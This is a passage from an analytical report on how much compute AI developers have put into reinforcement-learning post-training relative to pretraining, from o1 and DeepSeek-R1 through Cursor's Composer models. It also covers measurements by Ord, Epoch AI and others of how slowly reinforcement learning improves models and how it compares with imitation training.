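| January 2025 | DeepSeek-R1 | About $6\times10^{23}$ FLOP, 20% of its base model's pretraining | Outside estimate, cited by Epoch AI |
| April 2025 | OpenAI o3 | 10 times o1's | OpenAI's chart, with an axis that Epoch AI had to interpret |
| April 2025 | Nvidia Llama-Nemotron Ultra | About $10^{23}$ FLOP, under 1% of pretraining | Epoch AI's calculation from Nvidia's GPU hours |
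| April 2025 | Microsoft Phi-4-reasoning | Under $10^{20}$ FLOP, less than 0.01% of pretraining | Epoch AI's calculation from Microsoft's report |
| July 2025 | xAI Grok 4 | Roughly equal to pretraining | xAI's chart, as Ord reads it |
| August 2025 | OpenAI GPT-5 | Perhaps 10 times o3's | Ord's inference from benchmark charts |
| Early 2026 | Cursor Composer 1.5 | 20 times Composer 1's; all post-training exceeded pretraining | Cursor's announcement, secondhand |
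| March 2026 | Cursor Composer 2 | An unknown part of the 75% that Cursor added | Statement by a Cursor executive |
| 2026 | Cursor Composer 2.5 | An unknown part of the 85% that Cursor added | Caption on Cursor's website |
| 2026 | Most new Claude models | Not public; under $10^{26}$ FLOP for the whole run | Statement by an Anthropic co-founder |
| 2026 | Current OpenAI and Google models | Not public | |

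### The first reasoning models

When OpenAI launched o3, it showed a chart of scores on AIME, a hard American mathematics competition, against training compute. The highest compute plotted for o3 was ten times the highest for o1. The presenters did not explain which compute they meant, but Epoch AI concluded that it was almost certainly the reinforcement-learning stage alone, because the earliest version of o1 on the chart already scored about 25 percent with a ten-thousandth of o3's compute. A model with that little training in total would probably have failed at AIME. OpenAI therefore seems to have made this stage ten times bigger in the four months between o1 and o3. The chart gives no absolute amounts.

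DeepSeek-R1 is the best substitute for a compute disclosure for o1, because it scored about as well as o1 and DeepSeek published much more about its methods than OpenAI did. During reinforcement learning, R1 generated roughly 2 trillion tokens at a cost of about $1 million. Pretraining its base model, DeepSeek-V3, took about $3\times10^{24}$ FLOP, five times the compute used for reinforcement learning. OpenAI's models may have been larger or less efficiently trained, so o1's reinforcement learning could have used much more compute than R1's.

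Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning used about $4\times10^{19}$ FLOP for reinforcement learning, roughly 1/15,000 of what R1 used. The training ran for 90 steps, each with 64 problems and 8 attempts per problem. At about 10,000 tokens per attempt, a length that Epoch AI read off a graph, that comes to 460 million tokens. The model has 14 billion parameters, and training takes roughly 6 FLOP per parameter per token.

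Microsoft could use so little reinforcement learning because it first trained Phi-4-reasoning to imitate solutions from OpenAI's o3-mini, itself a reasoning model. Nvidia likewise trained Llama-Nemotron Ultra on solutions from DeepSeek-R1 before its own, fairly small, reinforcement-learning stage. Both companies resembled the firm in the game that copies its rival for 2 instead of paying 10. The percentages in the table exclude the reinforcement learning used to train the teacher models. For Llama-Nemotron Ultra, the excluded compute is larger than the compute counted, since R1's reinforcement learning took about $6\times10^{23}$ FLOP and Nvidia's own took about $10^{23}$.

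In a January 2025 essay quoted by Epoch AI, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that spending on the new reinforcement learning stage was "small for all players". He said that raising it from $0.1 million to $1 million was enough for huge gains, and that companies were working very quickly to raise it to hundreds of millions and then billions. OpenAI's researchers were also confident that they could scale up reinforcement learning rapidly.

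### Reaching the size of pretraining

xAI's launch video for Grok 4 included a chart with pretraining compute in white and reinforcement learning in orange, and Ord took it to mean that the second had roughly caught up with the first. Ord guessed in October 2025 that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic had not quite reached that point but were probably close.

How close xAI's reinforcement learning compute came to its pretraining compute depends on what the company counted. Graphics processors (GPUs) do less arithmetic per hour in reinforcement learning than in pretraining, because much of the time goes to generating rollouts. In *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, Denain and Wu (2026) assume that pretraining uses 15 to 35 percent of a GPU's peak speed and reinforcement learning 5 to 20 percent. If xAI's chart compared GPU time, and reinforcement learning ran at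 a third of pretraining's efficiency, equal areas would mean that reinforcement learning did a quarter of the total arithmetic.

Companies also may or may not count the rollouts. Federico Cassano, who led the research on Cursor's Composer 2, said in the Sequoia Capital podcast episode *How Cursor Trained Composer on Fireworks* that an update on a piece of text takes about three times as much arithmetic as generating it. At that ratio, a company that reported only the updates would leave out about a quarter of the stage's compute.

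Cursor has disclosed more than most companies, but only as proportions. Composer 1.5 started from the same pretrained model as Composer 1 and had 20 times as much reinforcement learning, according to Plushcap's *Introducing Composer 1.5*, a summary of Cursor's announcement. The marketing agency Digital Applied adds that its post-training used more compute than pretraining the base model. Post-training can include imitation, but Cassano described reinforcement learning as the only direction in which Cursor had pushed Composer 1. Outcome training therefore probably did use more compute than pretraining for Composer 1.5. If nearly all of the post-training was reinforcement learning, then Composer 1 must already have used more than 5 percent as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pretraining.

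### What Cursor's 85 percent includes

Cursor's *Introducing Composer 2.5* attributes 85 percent of the model's compute to "additional training and RL" in a chart caption. The chart has three parts, labeled Kimi K2, Kimi K2.5, and Composer training and RL. Cursor built Composer 2.5 on Kimi K2.5, a model with freely downloadable weights from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. So the remaining 15 percent is Moonshot's work, and the 85 percent is everything Cursor did afterward. Some accounts attribute the full 85 percent to reinforcement learning, but the figure also includes Cursor's other training.

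A good part of Cursor's training was imitation. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, from the AI education company DeepLearning.AI, Cursor followed the recipe it had used for Composer 2. In its technical report on Composer 2, Cursor says it continued Kimi K2.5's pretraining, mostly on code, then did a short round of supervised fine-tuning before starting reinforcement learning. Cassano said on the podcast that the continued pretraining was "almost sort of pre-training scale".

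Cursor has not said how the compute divides between the two kinds of training, but we can make a rough estimate for Composer 2. Lee Robinson, a Cursor vice president, said that about a quarter of that model's compute came from its base, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026). If "almost pre-training scale" means that the added imitation used about as much compute as the base had, it took another quarter, and reinforcement learning took the remaining half. If Cassano meant the number of tokens, or was speaking loosely, the split could be quite different.

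The two percentages are enough to calculate how much Cursor's own training grew. Both models began from the same Kimi checkpoint, so the compute used to train that checkpoint can serve as the unit. Composer 2 took 4 units in total, 3 of them Cursor's, and Composer 2.5 took about 6.7, of which Cursor added 5.7. Cursor's contribution nearly doubled from one model to the next, a much smaller increase than the twentyfold jump before it.

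Composer 2.5's reinforcement-learning stage combined outcome training with distillation. All the steps in a rollout share one reward, so a single mistake among hundreds of steps barely affects the training. When the model called a tool that didn't exist, for example, Cursor inserted a list of the available tools at that point as a hint and recorded how it changed the model's probabilities for its next words. Cursor then trained the model to give those probabilities without the hint, so the hinted model served as the teacher. Any compute figure for Cursor's "RL stage" would presumably include this distillation.

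The 85 percent also describes the compute behind the model rather than Cursor's own spending, because Cursor did not have to pay for Moonshot's pretraining. A company that starts with a strong, free model trained by imitation will naturally spend its money on later training, so Cursor's high share does not mean that a company pretraining its own models would choose the same balance.

### Why tenfold jumps could not continue

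A tenfold increase in reinforcement learning costs little while the stage is small. Suppose it makes up a share $s$ of a model's training compute, and the developer leaves pretraining as it was. Multiplying the stage by ten multiplies the total by

$$(1-s) + 10s = 1 + 9s$$

| Reinforcement learning before the increase | Share of the total, $s$ | Growth of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of pretraining | 1% | 1.09 times |
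| 10% of pretraining | 9% | 1.8 times |
| Equal to pretraining | 50% | 5.5 times |
| 10 times pretraining | 91% | 9.2 times |

Ord suggests that the move from o1 to o3 may have been like the first row, with OpenAI using ten times as much compute for reinforcement learning but only about 9 percent more overall. From Grok 4's position in the third row, the same tenfold increase would require more than five times the total compute. Ord estimated that by October 2025 developers had increased reinforcement learning compute about a millionfold since the earliest experiments, while at most doubling total training compute. Another millionfold increase would raise the total by nearly the same factor.

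Soon after o3's release, Epoch AI forecast that the growth rates of reinforcement learning compute and total training compute would converge, perhaps within a year. Reinforcement learning compute was growing tenfold every three to five months, while the total compute of the largest training runs was growing about fourfold a year. Because reinforcement learning is part of that total, it could not keep growing faster for long.

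A rough calculation shows where that timing comes from. Epoch AI put the largest training runs at the time above $10^{26}$ FLOP, at least 170 times the compute used for DeepSeek-R1's reinforcement learning. If reinforcement learning compute grows tenfold every four months, it grows a thousandfold in a year. If the largest runs grow fourfold over the same year, the gap shrinks by a factor of 250 a year, and a 170-fold gap closes after about 11 months, at the end of 2025. The gap closes in 8 months if each tenfold jump takes three months, and in 15 months if each takes five. It also closes in about 15 months if jumps take four months but the largest runs were five times Epoch AI's minimum.

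The slowdown after that point would be gradual. If a developer that has just reached parity keeps pretraining compute constant and increases its total compute fourfold each year, its reinforcement learning compute can grow by a factor of 7 in the first year, 4.4 in the second and 4.1 in the third. The developer could free some more compute by cutting pretraining, but only until there is no pretraining left to cut.

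Epoch AI also saw reasons growth might stop earlier. Developers need hard problems with checkable answers, and may not be able to find or write enough of them. It was also unclear how well reinforcement learning would work outside mathematics and coding.

### How GPT-5 came to use less compute than GPT-4.5

OpenAI had increased training compute about a hundredfold with each whole-numbered GPT model. GPT-5 broke the pattern, and Epoch AI thinks it very likely used less training compute than GPT-4.5, which came out earlier the same year. OpenAI has not published either figure, so the comparison is an outside estimate.

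The first reason is that the new reasoning methods could replace some pretraining. Epoch AI roughly estimates that a developer using them could cut pretraining compute about tenfold without losing performance. A model like GPT-4.5 might cost $200 million to pretrain and $2 million to post-train. With the new methods, $20 million of pretraining and the same $2 million of post-training could produce an equally good model, reducing the total from $202 million to $22 million. The exact saving depends on the benchmark, and the estimate rests on limited data.

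In that example, post-training's share of compute rises from 1 percent to 9 percent, although the developer uses no more compute for it. A rising share can therefore come from less pretraining compute as well as from more outcome training. Both probably contributed for GPT-5, since Epoch AI believes OpenAI scaled post-training as far as it could on a smaller model.

OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as big as GPT-4.5 and gotten something better still. Epoch AI thought lack of time was the main reason it didn't. Each rollout takes longer and costs more with a larger model, and researchers need many trial runs to find which settings work. They also need more good training problems, which take months to design and collect. OpenAI was in a hurry because Anthropic's models had been beating its own at coding, and people had been expecting a GPT-5 since late 2023. A smaller model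 is also cheaper to serve to customers, but Epoch AI was less sure how much that mattered, since OpenAI could have made a cheap model by distilling a large one.

This covers only the final training run. OpenAI's spending on compute for research and development rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5 probably took more compute than GPT-4.5 once experiments are included. Epoch AI expected OpenAI to return to larger final runs with GPT-6. OpenAI has since released GPT-6 models, but without the figures needed to check this prediction.

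### The projection in 2026

Reinforcement learning compute cannot have kept growing at its early 2025 pace, at least at Anthropic. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said in December 2026 that most of the year's Claude models, including some that advanced the state of the art, had each taken less than $10^{26}$ FLOP to train, often far less. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported his statement in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). If reinforcement learning compute had kept growing tenfold every four months from DeepSeek-R1's level, it would have reached about $2\times10^{28}$ FLOP by July 2026, about 190 times McCandlish's figure for an entire training run. Even from a starting point six times lower, it would have reached about 30 times that figure.

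So the first half of Epoch AI's projection looks right. Outsiders cannot check the second half, that growth would settle at about fourfold a year, because OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have not published how much compute they used for reinforcement learning on any of their current models, or its share of the total.

McCandlish's statement also casts some doubt on the fourfold figure. The largest runs were already above $10^{26}$ FLOP in 2025, but leading Claude models were still below that in 2026. Epoch AI had similarly noticed in September 2025 that most state-of-the-art models used less than three times the compute of GPT-4, which was then two and a half years old. The best models often didn't come from the largest runs. If a company's best models use less compute than the industry's largest, its limit on reinforcement learning compute is lower, and growth would have to slow sooner.

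Amodei's expectation of hundreds of millions of dollars is harder to check. At DeepSeek-V3's rate of about $6 million for $3\times10^{24}$ FLOP, a run of $10^{26}$ FLOP costs around $200 million, pretraining included. That would put the reinforcement-learning stage of most 2026 Claude models below $200 million. But each FLOP costs more in reinforcement learning because the GPUs run less efficiently. At a third of the efficiency, the same run would cost $600 million. Amodei may also have meant the whole effort, including experiments and the software environments in which models practice. Spending of that size is compatible with what Anthropic has disclosed, but nothing public confirms it.

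Cursor and SpaceXAI are training a much larger model from scratch with ten times as much total compute. They are using the Colossus 2 data center, which has the equivalent of a million Nvidia H100 GPUs. Cassano had said on the podcast that Cursor had tens of thousands of GPUs, compared with millions at the big laboratories. The increase in total compute fits the arithmetic of the earlier table. By Composer 2.5, most of the compute already went to Cursor's own training, so that training could no longer grow tenfold without a large increase in the total.

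OpenAI and Anthropic have both published pretraining losses for their recent models, which measure how well a model predicts text before any later training. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, released losses for models going back to GPT-3.5 in November 2026, and Anthropic's chief science officer responded with Anthropic's losses in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). Kaplan points out that pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement-learning stage, so the size of that stage cannot be inferred from either company's curve.

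Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had nearly identical pretraining losses but scored progressively higher on Anthropic's index of capabilities, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026). The improvement must have come mostly from later training, which included reinforcement learning but may also have included imitation.

In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for the evaluation group METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated that OpenAI's loss, measured on its own code, has fallen about seven times faster since February 2026 than it did from 2022 through 2025. This is a surprise for anyone who expected reinforcement learning to crowd out pretraining, and it follows Ord's statement in October 2025 that pretraining scaling had stalled. The faster fall might come from more compute, better data or better methods,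 and the curve does not separate them. But OpenAI clearly got much better at imitation training in 2026, after two years in which reinforcement learning had attracted most of the attention. If part of the cause was a bigger pretraining run, the compute OpenAI spent on reinforcement learning could have grown while its share of total compute fell.

Without figures, the best evidence that the reinforcement learning stage kept growing comes from people who follow the industry. In *RL Environments and RL for Science*, the analysts Kourabi and Patel (2026) wrote in January that the laboratories were "laser focused" on scaling compute for reinforcement learning. In a November talk at Cornell, *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, Lambert (2026) said that complete post-training at the frontier was rapidly moving out of reach for researchers without large budgets, much as pretraining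 had by the beginning of 2023. Lambert leads a laboratory that needs funding to do this work in the open, but the complaint would make little sense if the stage were still as cheap as it was for DeepSeek-R1.

### Experiments, and reasons

All these shares refer to final training runs, which are a small part of developers' spending on research compute. Denain and Wu estimated that the final runs of released models made up 9.6 percent of OpenAI's research and development compute spending in 2024. Their estimates were 22.6 percent for MiniMax and 12.3 percent for Z.ai, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they went public. The rest went to experiments, synthetic data and unreleased models. The estimates have wide error margins, and MiniMax's share falls to about 12 percent if its video models are excluded.

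Reinforcement learning may well need more of this exploratory work than pretraining does. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reported that the field lacked methods comparable to those for pretraining for predicting the results of larger runs, so developers must experiment. A laboratory could devote half of its final run to reinforcement learning and a much larger or smaller fraction of its experiments, without outsiders knowing. The experiments also improve the method, so a given amount of compute achieves more over time. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden*, a reply to Ord, argues that reinforcement learning has probably become substantially more efficient since o1 and o3. If so, compute figures understate the effective growth in outcome training.

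The figures in the table don't show why developers made these choices, because they would be much the same whether the necessity claim or the economic claim were true. Epoch AI's explanation of GPT-5 suggests that cost mattered. If $20 million of pretraining with the new methods matches $200 million without them, a developer could have reached that level by imitation but saved money by using the new methods. The explanation also suggests that competition mattered, since a company with more time might have post-trained a larger model. But in its reply to Ord, Epoch AI says that more reinforcement learning also lets models do tasks they could not do before, however long they were allowed to think, and for those tasks the saving on pretraining would be irrelevant.

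## Scaling measurements: what more reinforcement learning buys

In most published measurements, more reinforcement learning improves models slowly, and each further gain takes several times as much compute as the one before. This is partly because a model learns very little from each attempt. The results differ in how slow the improvement is and how much it helps to use better methods.

### One bit at the end of a long attempt

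In pretraining, a model can compare its prediction with the real text at every token. In outcome training, it may write tens of thousands of tokens and receive only a pass-or-fail signal. Ord quantified the difference in *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford AI Governance Initiative, 2025).

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 50,000 to 100,000 takes about 16 bits. Most tokens are much easier to guess than that, and Ord estimates that a model well into pretraining gains about 3 bits from each. A pass-or-fail reward, for a model that passes with probability $p$, carries on average

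$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. That is 1 bit if the model passes half the time, 0.47 if it passes one time in ten, and about 0.01 if it passes one time in a thousand. DeepSeek-R1 wrote about 12,000 tokens per AIME problem, so each token it generated returned less than a ten-thousandth of a bit, over 30,000 times less than in pretraining. On long software tasks, Ord guesses that a model might write a million tokens per attempt, which widens the gap to about 3 million. Ord's summary range is 1,000 to 1,000,000.

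The rewards in R1's reinforcement learning contained little information. If its rollouts averaged 10,000 tokens, the 2 trillion tokens it generated during training amount to 200 million rollouts. At one bit each, the rewards totaled at most 25 megabytes. Generating those tokens also took a lot of computing time, because a model has to generate a rollout one token at a time, as *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026) explains.

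Yet R1 became about as good as o1. Ord acknowledges that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and that some information is worth far more than other information. The exact wording of a hasty comment on a forum is worth almost nothing. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (2026) makes a similar point about supervised fine-tuning: a model that copies solutions has to absorb many details that have no bearing on whether they work, whereas a reward is only about that. If a model already knows a thousand ways to approach a problem, 10 bits are enough to single out the best one. (Whether models usually do have the ability beforehand is a separate dispute.)

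Developers can also get more out of each rollout. Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes how Microsoft trained its first in-house reasoning model. The model tried each problem 16 times, and Microsoft kept only the problems with a pass rate of 5 to 80 percent. It then raised the number of attempts to 128 and narrowed the range to 10 to 80 percent. By the formula above, every problem it kept returned at least 0.47 bits per rollout. Microsoft also capped rollouts at 8,000 tokens initially and raised the cap in stages to 128,000.

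Another option is to reward intermediate steps, which gives the model more frequent feedback. However, *Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (2026) points out that using a second model to score the steps takes additional compute. Developers can also choose how to allocate a fixed number of rollouts. *IsoCompute Playbook* (2026) recommends covering more problems when the budget allows few training steps, and making more attempts at each problem when it allows many.

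Ord suspects that the main drawback of learning so few bits is that models improve less broadly. Pretraining on everything people write improved models at thousands of things nobody had in mind, while reinforcement learning improves them mainly at the tasks developers choose. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (Cheng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) provides some support for this. In one experiment, two open models were trained with reinforcement learning on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. Both got better at mathematics, but on many other tasks one improved while the other got worse. If that is typical, a developer who wants a better model for law or accounting can't count on getting one by training on mathematics.

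### Two slopes on OpenAI's chart

OpenAI launched o1 with two graphs of its AIME scores. One plots the score against reinforcement-learning compute, and the other against inference compute, which a trained model uses to answer questions. On both graphs, the compute axis is logarithmic and covers a hundredfold range, and the points lie roughly on a straight line. Ord noticed that the reinforcement-learning line is only about half as steep as the inference line.

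| Graph | Score | Increase in compute | Points gained per tenfold increase | Increase needed to go from 20% to 80% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1, more inference | 20% to 80% | 100 times | 30 | 100 times |
| o1, more reinforcement learning | 33% to 66% | 100 times | 16.5 | About 4,300 times |
| o1 and o3, more reinforcement learning | 26% to 88% | 10,000 times | 15.5 | About 7,400 times |

Ord rounds the reinforcement-learning slope to exactly half of the inference slope, or 15 points per tenfold increase. Going from 20 to 80 percent then takes four tenfold increases instead of two, which is 10,000 times the compute instead of 100. On a logarithmic axis, halving the slope squares the multiple:

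$$k_{\text{RL}} = k_{\text{inference}}^{\,2}$$

By the same rule, ten times as much reinforcement learning is worth about 3.2 times as much inference.

The third row comes from the chart OpenAI showed at o3's launch, which used another version of AIME. The chart covers a much wider range than the o1 graph, and its line kept rising at about the same rate through the tenfold increase from o1 to o3. In a separate OpenAI chart, o1 needed about three times as many tokens as o3 to reach the same score, which also fits the rule. Ord found the same threefold gap between o3 and GPT-5 on two other benchmarks, but this is weaker evidence because Ord inferred GPT-5's tenfold increase from the gap itself.

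The comparison of slopes probably understates the value of reinforcement learning. Ord compared Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with its predecessor and found only a modest improvement when both wrote answers of the same length. Most of the gain came from reasoning about 30 times longer, which the earlier model could not do productively. The extra inference was useful only because of the prior reinforcement learning, so a developer can't simply substitute one for the other.

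Ord also compared reinforcement learning with pretraining. According to two earlier estimates, a hundredfold increase in pretraining, the usual jump from one GPT model to the next, is about equivalent to 1,000 times more inference. By the squaring rule, the same jump would take a million times more reinforcement learning. For Grok 4, Ord calculated, that would mean replacing each of the 200,000 GPUs in xAI's data center with five new data centers of the same size, and using five years of the world's electricity to run them. The figure is the product of several rough estimates, but even if it were a thousand times too high, no company could afford such a run today.

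### What a tenfold increase costs and saves

Increasing reinforcement learning compute tenfold adds only about 9 percent to total training compute if it starts at 1 percent of pretraining compute, but multiplies the total by 5.5 if it starts equal to pretraining compute. On Ord's slopes, the benefit is the same in both cases, but the second increase uses a hundred times as much extra compute.

Holding the model's score fixed makes it possible to estimate the benefit in money. If ten times more reinforcement learning lets a model reach the same score with 3.2 times fewer tokens, it cuts the cost of serving customers by 68 percent. The larger training run pays for itself once the savings over the model's lifetime exceed the extra cost of training. The table assumes that a unit of compute costs the same in training and serving.

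| Reinforcement learning before the increase | Extra training compute | Serving bill at which it pays for itself |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of pretraining | 0.09 times pretraining | 0.13 times pretraining |
| 10% of pretraining | 0.9 times pretraining | 1.3 times pretraining |
| Equal to pretraining | 9 times pretraining | 13 times pretraining |
| 10 times pretraining | 90 times pretraining | 130 times pretraining |

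According to Ord, the leading developers already spend more on serving their models than on training them. That is easily enough for the first row. The third row would require an extremely popular model, although this calculation counts only savings, not any new customers a better model might attract.

### Epoch AI's reply

In February 2026 Epoch AI published a reply that accepted much of this. Epoch AI agreed that for tasks a model can already solve with enough thinking, more inference is often a better use of compute than more reinforcement learning. But it thought the 10,000-fold figure rested on too little evidence, just a few points read off charts whose axes had no numbers. Ord had already dealt with part of that objection. The November 2025 version of Ord's essay *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* includes a copy of the o1 chart with relative compute marked on it, and the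 range is indeed a hundredfold. The evidence still comes from only one company, one kind of test and two models.

Epoch AI's stronger objection was that the slope isn't fixed. In one published comparison, a newer training method had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a standard method that scores each rollout against other attempts at the same problem. Doubling Ord's slope would cut the 10,000-fold increase to a hundredfold one, the same as for inference. The comparison used far less compute than o1 or o3, so the advantage might not hold at their scale. Still, OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning more efficient while it was such a small part of the budget, and Epoch AI thought methods had probably improved a lot since. It also noted that developers had put much of their effort into new kinds of tasks beyond mathematics and coding, where progress would not show up on an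 AIME chart.

Ord had also argued that long reasoning is a permanent expense because developers pay for it on every query. Epoch AI replied that the cost of reaching any given level of capability falls by very roughly 5 to 10 times a year. In April 2025, o4-mini needed 43 million output tokens to score about 27 percent on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. That December, GPT-5.2 needed 5 million to get about the same score. GPT-5.2's tokens cost more, so the total cost fell only about threefold in eight months, or about fivefold at an annual rate.

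The savings come from better chips, more efficient software, models that reason more concisely, and distillation of large models into small ones. Epoch AI warned that the trend might slow, because very small models may never make good agents. Distilled models also seem more brittle than their benchmark scores suggest. Epoch AI's older data showed prices falling by a factor of 9 to 900 per year, but it now considers those figures poor evidence for reasoning models.

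### ScaleRL and the shape of the curve

The newer method in Epoch AI's example was ScaleRL, a training recipe that Khatri and colleagues developed at Meta and several universities. They wanted to make reinforcement learning predictable enough that a developer could test ideas in small runs before paying for a large one. The whole study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. (A GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour.)

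They mostly trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics problems with checkable answers, holding back 1,000 problems for testing. Every 100 steps they measured how often the model solved the held-back problems, and they fitted an S-shaped curve to the results:

$$R_C = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_C$ is the pass rate after compute $C$, $R_0$ is the starting pass rate, and $A$ is the ceiling the model would approach with unlimited compute. The model reaches half of its eventual gain at $C_{\text{mid}}$, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. For the largest run, a curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the results of the next 50,000.

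In one set of experiments, ScaleRL had a $B$ of about 2. With that value, a model has made 9 percent of its total gain at about a third of $C_{\text{mid}}$ and 91 percent at about three times $C_{\text{mid}}$. This roughly tenfold increase in compute therefore produces 82 percent of the total gain, while the next tenfold increase produces only about 9 percent. A single figure for the gain from ten times more compute can be badly misleading unless we also know where the model is on the curve.

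Methods differed in their performance ceilings. In one comparison, storing the numbers in the model's last layer more precisely raised the estimated ceiling from 52 to 61 percent. Larger batches and longer rollouts also raised it, though both slowed early progress. Some methods that looked best in short runs fell behind in long ones. Many other popular adjustments only helped the model reach much the same ceiling sooner. Starting with a better model greatly reduced the compute needed. Llama 4 Scout, a much larger model, beat the small model's performance with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute.

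The accurate predictions were for problems drawn from the same collection as the training problems. Khatri and colleagues also got clean curves when they added coding, but they left multi-turn agent tasks, which attract much of the commercial interest, for future work.

### Straight line or plateau

Later studies have tested how reliably such curves predict further training. Cheng and colleagues fitted both an S-curve and a straight line (on a logarithmic compute axis) to the first 200 steps of two training runs, then continued to step 350, nearly doubling the compute. The two fits were almost identical over the first 200 steps. After that, the run trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the run that included coding problems leveled off. Predictions were reliable for mathematics but less so for coding and planning. The o1 and o3 points alone therefore aren't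 enough to tell whether Ord's straight line through them would have continued or bent soon afterward.

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) pretrained small models on records of human chess games and then rewarded them for solving chess puzzles. They tested 36 combinations of the two stages. Each tenfold increase in reinforcement learning added a roughly constant amount to the score, and that amount was larger for models that had seen more pretraining tokens. For a model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute to spend on reinforcement learning rose from 5 to 32 percent as the total compute budget grew.

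A billion-parameter language model trained on mathematical text showed the same link between pretraining and slope. These models are tiny by commercial standards, but the result suggests that spending on imitation makes later outcome training more productive. A company that improves its pretraining might therefore have more reason to pay for outcome training.

Meta and Microsoft AI have also reported steady gains. In Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026), accuracy rises linearly with the logarithm of training steps, and the model also improves steadily on tasks it did not train on. Microsoft AI reports the same pattern over thousands of steps. However, both companies plot accuracy against steps, and some steps take more compute than others. Microsoft's limit on rollout length grew sixteenfold during training, so later steps probably took much more compute, and a graph against compute would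 look flatter. Microsoft also switched to newer pretrained models during the run, which may account for some of the improvement.

### Ord's forecast a year later

In October 2025, Ord expected another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning to bring perhaps one more jump in reasoning beyond GPT-5, followed by "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling". In the November version, Ord allowed for "another jump or two" from 10 or 100 times more reinforcement learning. Ord concluded that developers might have lost the ability to turn more compute into more intelligence.

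Models kept improving quickly through 2026. The narrow forecast about cheap scaling still looks right, since most of the year's Claude models used too little total compute for the old pace of tenfold increases to have continued. But the broader conclusion has held up badly, because it depended on the return on compute staying roughly fixed, and developers found ways to raise it. Meta says its new pretraining methods match its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. OpenAI's pretraining also began improving much faster in 2026. Nobody outside the companies can tell how much of the year's progress came from reinforcement learning.

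### Low returns and strong pressure

Ord's slopes measure points on a test per unit of compute, whereas a company cares about revenue per dollar. In the two-firm game, each firm bought outcome training because it cost 10 and moved 20 of the market, regardless of how much compute the 10 paid for.

A small gain in reliability can also be worth a lot on long jobs. An agent that gets each step right 95 percent of the time finishes a 20-step job without a mistake 36 percent of the time, and one that gets each step right 98 percent of the time does so 67 percent of the time. A customer who has to redo every failed job might pay far more for the second agent, even if the extra three points took ten times as much reinforcement learning. When reinforcement learning cost only 1 percent as much as pretraining, a developer hardly needed such customers to justify a tenfold increase, because it added so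 little to the total cost.

The falling cost of any given capability complicates this. A company that spends heavily to be first at some task can expect rivals to offer the same ability at a fifth or a tenth of the price a year later, partly through distillation. That leaves it less time to earn the money back, but if it stops improving, it will soon have nothing special to sell. Buyers who already have a good enough model are usually better off waiting for a cheaper copy. The pressure to do more outcome training should therefore be strongest where customers want the best model available, and weaker where imitation suffices, which are the cases that matter most to the economic claim.

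Microsoft's decision is a partial exception. Microsoft AI grants that distilling another company's model is a faster way to acquire ability, but it chose to teach its model to reason through reinforcement learning, without first giving it examples of reasoning to copy. It says imitated intelligence lacks the "steerability and robustness essential to long, enduring climbs". On that view, a company may pay for outcome training even when a copy would satisfy today's customers, because it expects to need a model it can keep improving.

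## Controlled comparisons: where imitation matches outcome training

Microsoft AI decided against distillation because it predicted that copied ability would eventually stop improving. Other researchers have compared imitation and outcome training directly, on the same tasks and often from the same starting model. In some comparisons, a model that has only imitated text comes close to the score of its outcome-trained counterpart, or beats it. In others, the imitation-trained model matches that score only by copying a teacher that had probably learned from rewards. On some tasks, it falls short even with a thousand attempts. The economic claim depends on how common each result is.

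### A coding agent trained without tests

Song and colleagues' model learned to imitate only logs that had passed tests. Shen, Tormoen and colleagues (2026) removed that requirement in *SERA*. Their small team, from the Allen Institute for AI and two universities, trained a 32-billion-parameter coding agent by imitation alone.

A teacher model first receives a piece of software, a function chosen at random and a vague instruction that some kind of problem affects it, such as unclear code. The teacher makes whatever change seems right, which produces a patch $P_1$. It then writes a description of the change, like the request a programmer might get from a colleague. In a fresh attempt, the teacher sees only this description and tries to make the same change, producing a patch $P_2$. The researchers compare the two:

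$$r = \frac{|P_2 \cap P_1|}{|P_1|}$$

Here $r$ is the share of lines in the first patch that reappear in the second. If the first patch has 10 lines and the second reproduces 6 of them, $r$ is 0.6. The researchers call this soft verification. It doesn't involve running any tests, so both patches could be wrong.

Even this check mattered little. In training sets of up to 7,400 examples, models learned about equally well from logs with $r$ of at least 0, 0.25 or 0.75 and from logs with a perfect match. The researchers suggest that models can still learn from a flawed log how to find the right file and turn a request into an edit. The evidence is a little thin, because the result fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.066), and a few runs per threshold could easily miss a modest difference. Still, the best SERA model learned from logs that nobody had filtered for agreement or correctness.

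The table gives scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real bug reports. The limits are on context length, the amount of text a model can process at once.

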